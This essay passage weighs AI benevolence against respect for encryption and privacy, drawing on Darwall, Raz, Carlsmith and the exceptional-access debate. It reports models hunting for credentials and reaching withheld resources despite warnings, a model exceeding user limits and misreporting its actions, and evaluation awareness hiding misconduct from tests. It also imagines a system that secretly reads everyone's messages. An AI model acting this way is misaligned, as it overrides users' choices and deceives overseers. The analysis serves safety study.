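A small calculation shows how harm can increase while misconduct becomes rarer. Suppose that an older agent breaks into protected files twice in every 1,000 tasks and exposes the records of 10 people each time. A newer agent does it only once, but finds a password that opens a whole archive and exposes 100 people. The expected harm per 1,000 tasks is

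older agent: 2 × 10 = 20 people exposed
newer agent: 1 × 100 = 100 people exposed.

The rate has fallen by half and the damage per case has risen tenfold, so the expected harm per task is 0.5 × 10 = 5 times as great. The newer agent could break in at most once in 5,000 tasks without doing more harm than the older one. If people also gave it three times as much work, the total harm would be fifteen times as great. The newer agent could care more about privacy, and so break in less often, and still expose more people.

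The numbers are invented, but Anthropic describes some incidents of this kind. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials, and in several cases gained access to resources that Anthropic had withheld. Sometimes they did so after the surrounding software had warned them not to work around an obstacle. During training, the model sometimes recovered information hidden from it as part of the task. Anthropic's tools flagged attempts to gain extra access in about 0.2 per cent of training episodes.

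Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during such episodes and regularly found representations of rule violation and concealment. This evidence comes from the time of the act, unlike a model's later judgment of its own conduct, but it doesn't show whether or how those representations affected the decision.

All of the most severe incidents involved earlier versions, and Anthropic changed the training in response. It considers the final version greatly improved, though not free of the problem. Successive versions of one model presumably differ much less in capability than models from different years, so this comparison supports the claim that better training improves conduct. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because Anthropic made several changes and some versions were used more than others.

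### Scores and risk ratings

Anthropic's later models don't show a steady improvement either. The company placed Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on tests of behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the company as rating that model's risk very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating from "very low" to "low". Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low", although the company said this model had the best results yet on its main test of behaviour.

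| Model | Conduct in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Best so far | Probably the greatest so far |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Slightly behind Mythos Preview | Very low |
| Opus 5 | No new concerns | Very low |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Mixed on harmful and sensitive requests | Low |
| Opus 5.5 | Best so far on the main test | Low |

Anthropic attributes the higher rating to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A risk rating also takes into account what a model could do and what safeguards surround it. It can therefore rise while conduct improves, so the higher rating doesn't mean that the September models behaved worse.

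The main test is an automated audit that puts Claude in simulated situations, roughly 2,000 of them according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model is much less likely than other recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. An agent that stays within its limits should open fewer files without permission. But the system card reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about tracking and surveillance, which are closer to privacy than most of what the audit covers. It also reports that, in tests of agents without the usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

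Anthropic chose these tests, ran most of them and sells the models. It does publish unfavourable results, and it says that the tests for Mythos Preview didn't reuse the prompts or detailed scenarios from training. Outside organisations, including METR, also tested Opus 5.5 before its release. But the claim that Opus 5.5's conduct is the best so far is based on Anthropic's own audit.

The models may also recognise the tests. From Mythos Preview's internal activity, Anthropic estimated that the model privately considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29 per cent of the conversations in the company's main set of behavioural tests. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 test conversations, and never when it suspects a test. Its rate of misconduct in the other 71 per cent is then 1 ÷ 0.71, or about 1.4 in 1,000, so suspicion at this level would hide less than a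 third of the misconduct. If the model suspected a test 95 per cent of the time, the true rate would be 20 in 1,000.

That calculation assumes that Anthropic's method detects most suspicions and that the tests otherwise resemble real work. The second assumption failed for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's automated audit couldn't reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which the worst incidents took place, and a 24-hour round of testing before internal use missed them too. They were discovered only when employees used the model. So even a model that never suspected it was being tested could have scored well for reasons that didn't apply to its real work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the possibility that a model's propensities change suddenly with scale, in which case the good conduct of one generation would be a poor guide to the next.

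### A more capable model that OpenAI didn't release

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relies on a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It would carry on without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) says that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

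In this case, capability clearly rose while conduct got worse. That doesn't refute the claim that the two usually rise together, and OpenAI didn't report rates comparable to Anthropic's. But the case shows that comparing only released models can be misleading. A chart of the models OpenAI has sold would leave this one out, so conduct would appear to follow capability more closely than it did inside the company.

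The reports also suggest why capability and benevolence did not rise together. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", in which a model stops before it has finished a task. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it was hard to keep an agent within its authority and still have it push through obstacles. Encryption is one such obstacle, so an agent that has learnt to persist must distinguish a file that won't open because of a fault from one that somebody locked, and treat the lock as a reason to stop. Anthropic likewise found that Mythos Preview most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked the access a task required or when a fault had blocked it.

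Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. If a later version is just as good at complex tasks and stays within its limits, that will be evidence that the training was at fault. If it behaves better only as it becomes less persistent, the trade-off Jain described will be harder to avoid.

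## Benevolence that does not include respect

A highly capable and benevolent system may still read people's encrypted messages, because doing so can help people. Suppose a messaging service asks such a system to keep its million users safe. The messages are encrypted, but the system holds the keys. It can explain why people want privacy and what they could lose without it. It also knows that some users are threatening former partners, grooming children or swindling the elderly. Because some users would refuse if asked, it decides to read every message without asking them and report only the abuse it finds.

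Unlike the blackmailer, this system cares about people for their own sake. It counts their wish for privacy as a reason against reading, but thinks other reasons outweigh it.

Many people would say that weighing the harms is the right way to decide, because confidentiality is one interest among others. Suppose that reading the messages of a million users does each of them a harm of 1, and that each serious case of abuse does a harm of 10,000. Reading everything then does a total harm of 1,000,000. The system should do it if it prevents 200 cases, which avoids a harm of 2,000,000, but not if it prevents only 50, which avoids 500,000. This approach gives serious weight to the victims of abuse and shows which facts would change the decision.

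But the result depends on what counts as harm to each user. If reading a message harms people only when somebody exposes or misuses the contents, a discreet system does hardly any harm. Suppose it never leaks anything, nobody learns what it is doing, and the harm falls to 0.005 per user. The total for a million users is then 5,000, and preventing a single case would justify reading all their messages. Hiding the reading better would therefore make it easier to justify, although most users would probably think the secrecy made it worse. Someone who weighs interests can reasonably count having one's messages read without knowing it as a further harm, but enough prevented abuse would still outweigh it.

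### A person's choice as a limit

In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two attitudes that people call respect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) explains, appraisal respect means thinking highly of someone's character, and people can earn it or lose it. Recognition respect means giving appropriate weight to some fact about a person when deciding what to do, and staying within the limits that fact sets. A judge who despises a defendant can still have recognition respect for the defendant's right to a fair trial.

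Caring about a person doesn't guarantee recognition respect for her. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, compares two stages of a daughter's life. When she is very young, her parents may make her eat healthy food over her protests, because they can properly consider only her welfare. When she visits them in middle age, it is objectionable for them even to urge her to eat her broccoli after she has refused. Darwall argues that the main problem is that they fail to recognise her authority to make such choices herself. They would fail in this even if their pestering made her better off, which it almost certainly wouldn't.

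The messaging system treats some of its users the way those parents treat their daughter. If it reads a woman's messages to find out whether she is falling for a swindler, it may be right about the swindler and still have made a decision that was hers to make.

But much of the abuse that worries the system hurts other people, so an objection to paternalism doesn't cover it. Another of Darwall's points does. Suppose that interfering with one person's choices would shock someone else out of interfering with a third person's in exactly the same way. One interference will happen whatever you do. If interference were only a bad outcome to minimise, you would have no reason on balance to hold back. Someone who accepts a constraint has a reason not to interfere *herself*. Similarly, a system that respected its users would not think it acceptable to read one person's messages merely because doing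 so kept another person's private.

Darwall accepts that other reasons may outweigh such a constraint, but Kant held that persons set an absolute limit on how we may treat them. Some philosophers think respect includes protecting people from their own harmful decisions, and they might see the messaging system as more respectful than Darwall would.

Stephen Hudson distinguishes other kinds of respect, two of which apply to encryption. A mountaineer has "obstacle respect" for the weather because it could stop her from reaching the top. A person shows "directive respect" for a request or a rule by intentionally complying with it. A thief may have great obstacle respect for a strong cipher and lose all of it when he finds the key. Once encryption can't stop someone from reading a file and only signals that they shouldn't, only directive respect, of the two, can still protect the file.

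### Reasons not to act on other reasons

A limit set by a person's choice, even one that can sometimes give way, could rule out acting on some of the reasons for crossing it as well as weigh against them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called a reason not to act on certain other reasons an exclusionary reason. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, explains the idea with a promise to meet a friend for lunch. On the day, you are a bit tired and a neighbour invites you to a delicious brunch. Both facts are good reasons not to go to the lunch, and the promise doesn't cancel them, but you shouldn't break the promise because of them. A promise provides both an exclusionary reason and an ordinary reason to keep it, a combination Raz called a protected reason.

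Other reasons can still outweigh a protected reason. If an elderly relative urgently needs help, you may miss the lunch, because the promise doesn't exclude that kind of reason. An excluded reason also still matters in some ways. Heuer describes a parent who promises to choose a school only for the child's sake. If the best school is far away and expensive, the cost and the commute are still burdens, even though the parent shouldn't base the decision on them.

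In the sealed file example, an agent that gave confidentiality a weight (w) of 6 left the file alone when the answer was worth 10 to it. It read the file when the answer was worth 100, because 0.9 × 100 − 6 = 84 is more than the 50 it expected from honest search. Now suppose that the owner's encryption gives the agent an exclusionary reason not to read the file just to get the answer. When it considers the file, it leaves out the value of the answer and counts only the breach:

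sealed file: −6
honest search: 0.5 × 100 = 50

The agent would search honestly however much the answer was worth. But suppose that an unconscious patient needs treatment, and the agent has to find out which drug would kill her. As before, it would find the answer with probability 0.9 by reading the file and 0.5 by searching honestly. If the encryption doesn't exclude the patient's need as a reason to read the file, and the agent values the information at 100, reading the file is worth 84 and honest search is worth 50, so the agent reads the file.

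So the agent ignores a large gain of one kind and acts on an equally large gain of another. A single weight can't produce this pattern, because the agent would read the file in both cases if w were below 40, and in neither if w were above 40. Someone who weighs interests could reproduce the pattern by giving the agent's own convenience no weight in the decision to read, but that is close to what Raz proposed. Some philosophers think that exclusionary reasons are ordinary reasons under another description. Noam Gur accepts that there could be such reasons but denies that it is reasonable to ignore valid considerations completely.

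Raz's theory also requires less than respect does. Heuer points out that an exclusionary reason limits only the reasons for which you may *break* a promise. If you keep a promise to meet someone for lunch because you expect to enjoy it, you have done nothing wrong. Likewise, a clerk who leaves her rival's bid closed out of boredom hasn't acted on an excluded reason, but respect would require her to leave it closed because it is protected.

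The messaging system's case depends on which reasons the users' encryption excludes. It plausibly excludes the system's opinion of what would be good for the user herself, but not good evidence that a particular user is about to hurt somebody. The system's actual reason lies between these, since it suspects that some of the million are abusers but doesn't know which. Raz's theory explains how such a reason could be excluded but doesn't determine whether it is.

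### Promoting people's good and responding to their preferences

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks something is missing in an agent that wants only to bring about good outcomes. He compares a paperclip maximiser with a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible. Both would prefer to put all available matter to one use, and in theory, with enough power, both would replace existing people with whatever served that use better. He thinks a nice agent also responds directly to the preferences of those it deals with. If they don't want it to kill them, that is itself a reason not to, though other reasons could outweigh it.

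In this sense a system can be benevolent without being nice. The messaging system aims to protect its users, and it might consult their preferences only to predict what will keep them safe. A nice system would treat "I don't want you to read this" as a reason not to read it, before considering whether reading it would help the user.

Carlsmith doesn't think we should simply satisfy as many preferences as possible, partly because some people have cruel ones. He also singles out "meddling preferences", which are preferences about what other people do within a sphere that is properly their own. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who fill their garages with paperclips. Their neighbours may think this wastes metal, but a liberal would leave them alone.

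The distinction matters if the messaging system holds a vote. Suppose 900,000 users want it to read everyone's messages and 100,000 object. If it counts all preferences equally, it should read them all. But the majority's wish to have *other* people's messages read is a meddling one. The system could instead read a message only if both the sender and the recipient have agreed. If people write to each other at random, that covers 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of messages. Because a conversation belongs to both people, the system also needs a rule for the 18 per cent of messages where only one of them has agreed.

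Carlsmith agrees that preventing serious harm can justify crossing a boundary, often because another violation is taking place behind it, as when somebody abuses a child at home. This is a good reason to read an abuser's messages but a weaker reason to read everyone's, because the system would be crossing a million boundaries to find a few hundred violations. Carlsmith admits that people have no settled ethic of boundaries, and he doesn't claim that many other kinds of agent would arrive at one. Greater intelligence might therefore make the messaging system better at protecting people without leading it to such an ethic.

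### The dispute over exceptional access

People who understand encryption well also disagree about when somebody may override it. For decades, governments have asked companies to design encrypted products so that investigators can read the contents when the law allows, an arrangement specialists call exceptional access. In 2014 James Comey, then director of the FBI, said he wanted a "front door" with court orders and clear rules, not a secret back door. After the murders at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, the British prime minister David Cameron argued that the country should not allow a means of communication that the government could not read even with a warrant signed by the home secretary.

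The British government still argues this way. A spokesperson quoted by Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, said that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that the online world is no different. They added that strict safeguards apply, that the government never has direct access to a company's data, and that elected governments and independent judges should decide such matters, not technology companies. This case is stronger than the messaging system's, because an investigator with a warrant has grounds to suspect a particular person and has persuaded a judge that those grounds are good enough.

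Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, accept that investigators may carry out lawful surveillance orders that meet the requirements of human rights. Their objection is to what companies would have to build. They describe three general problems:

1. Many services now delete each key immediately after use, so that a thief who breaks in can't read earlier messages. Exceptional access would require them to reverse this practice.
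2. It would add complicated new features to a vast number of programs, and every new feature can create weaknesses. Because investigators would use these features in secret, testing them would be difficult.
3. Whoever held the keys that opened everything would be an obvious target for thieves. Investigators want rapid access, so the keyholder couldn't use the usual precautions, such as keeping the keys offline or dividing them among several people.

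Abelson and colleagues add that if one country demanded access, others would be encouraged to do the same, and ask whether a British developer whose app has Chinese users would have to give access to the Chinese police. The risk of theft also grows with the number of countries that hold keys. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing any one government's keys. If 30 governments hold keys to the same service and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses them in a given year is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent.

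The comparison with homes and parcels is incomplete. When the police search one house, the neighbours' locks stay as strong as before, but when a company builds exceptional access, it weakens the protection of people whom nobody suspects. Abelson and colleagues also doubt that investigators need exceptional access as badly as they say. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that wiretaps would be useless within three years, and since then investigators have gained more effective means of surveillance. However, these methods do little to help when the only evidence is on an encrypted phone.

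The British dispute concerns Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to an iCloud account on the user's devices, so that Apple can't read the contents. The government sent Apple a technical capability notice, which Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group, describes as a secret order to change a service so that the state can use its investigatory powers. The order would cover iCloud customers worldwide, according to a court filing reported in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025. In August 2026, Constantin's *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* reported that the government had since narrowed its demand to British users and that Apple had returned to the tribunal to challenge it.

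In *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed on 19 November 2026 that the notice exists, which the government had refused to do for almost two years. The tribunal will consider whether the notice is lawful in a hearing in the first half of 2027. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that the feature is still unavailable in Britain, although iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted. The government says it is only asking Apple to keep an ability the company has used for years to help the police, while Apple says it has never built a back door and never will.

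The European Union's dispute is closer to the messaging system case. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material, including in encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning, which they then had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

People on both sides of these disputes understand what encryption is for. Whitfield Diffie, who helped to introduce public-key encryption, and Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, co-wrote *Keys under doormats*. Technical officials at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, were more sympathetic to exceptional access. Martin reports that they argued in 2018 that criminals wouldn't simply change services if they learnt of such a scheme. The two sides disagree partly about facts. If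 somebody invented a form of access that only an honest judge could use, *Keys under doormats* would lose its main argument. But some people would still object because they want private conversations that no official can open, and the remaining disagreement would be about how much that matters.

### When opening the file serves its owner

A system can also protect encryption too rigidly. In a ransomware attack, criminals break into a computer, encrypt the owner's files and demand money for the key. Suppose a hospital asks a system to recover its patient records after such an attack. A system with the rule "never break encryption" would refuse, which would protect the attackers' leverage over the hospital. The hospital has the right to read the records, even though only the attackers have the key.

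Breaking this cipher shows no disrespect, because the encryption doesn't express the patients' or the hospital's wish for privacy. Carlsmith's point about boundaries also applies, since only the attackers have crossed one. The patients' privacy still matters, but the system can decrypt and return the records while reading only what it needs to check that the recovery worked.

A woman who has forgotten the password to her own files is a harder case, because an impostor could tell the same story. Suppose that 95 per cent of people who ask for this help are the owners, that recovery is worth 10 to an owner, and that opening the files for an impostor does a harm of 100. If the system helps everyone, the expected value per request is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If it helps nobody, the value is zero. If it asks for proof of ownership, which 90 per cent of owners and 10 per cent of impostors can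 give, the value is 0.855 × 10 − 0.005 × 100 = 8.05, so asking for proof is the best of the three. The system weighs these risks only because it doesn't know whether it has the owner's permission, not because it thinks a large enough benefit to others would justify violating her privacy.

| Case | Who encrypted the content | Whose content it is | Does the owner want it opened? |
|---|---|---|---|
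| Scanning of all messages | The service, for its users | The users' | Some do not |
| Search under a warrant | The suspect, or a service for him | The suspect's | No, but a judge has approved |
| Ransomware | The attackers | The victim's | Yes |
| Forgotten password | The owner | The owner's | Yes, if she is who she says she is |

Unlike a rule that mentions only encryption, a system that understands the purpose of encryption can distinguish these cases. This is an advantage of explaining rules to a model, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude.

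### Real exceptions and convenient ones

The same flexibility lets a system find exceptions that suit it. MiniMax M2.7, for example, dismissed patients' disqualifying test results as data entry errors. An agent trying to read an encrypted file can likewise decide that the owner would not mind, or that the file may contain evidence of a crime.

Even an unbiased system would make many mistakes if real exceptions were rare. Suppose it comes across 10,000 protected files, ought to open 10 of them, and judges each file correctly 99 per cent of the time. It will open about 10 files rightly and about 100 wrongly, so about nine in ten of its openings will be mistakes. A system that never opened any files would make only 10 mistakes, but these could be more serious, since someone may die because a file stayed closed. If each missed exception does more than about ten times the harm of a wrongful opening,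 the system that uses its judgement does less harm overall.

This gives some support to an argument Carlsmith describes, that an agent concerned with outcomes may do better by following fixed norms than by calculating each case. Limited or biased minds calculate badly, and a norm may reflect experience that no single calculation captures. Carlsmith adds that people can also trust the wrong norms.

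Researchers could look for convenient exceptions by giving a system pairs of cases that differ only in whether it would gain by opening the file. If it finds emergencies mainly in the cases where it would gain, its exceptions are probably convenient ones. A real exception should also depend on facts that somebody else can check, such as a ransom note or a proof of ownership. In Raz's terms, these tests would help show whether an excluded reason is affecting the decision while being described as a different reason.

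They would be less useful against the messaging system, which gains nothing for itself and may be right that abuse is taking place, but has avoided asking anyone else. The hospital and the woman with the forgotten password both asked for help, so the system needed only to confirm who they were. A suspect won't agree to a search, which is why the police have to persuade a judge. The messaging system could let users choose whether it reads their conversations, help those who receive threats to report them, and take its evidence about a particular suspect to a court. It would probably miss some abuse that reading everything would catch, and a system that cared only about preventing abuse would see that as a reason not to ask.
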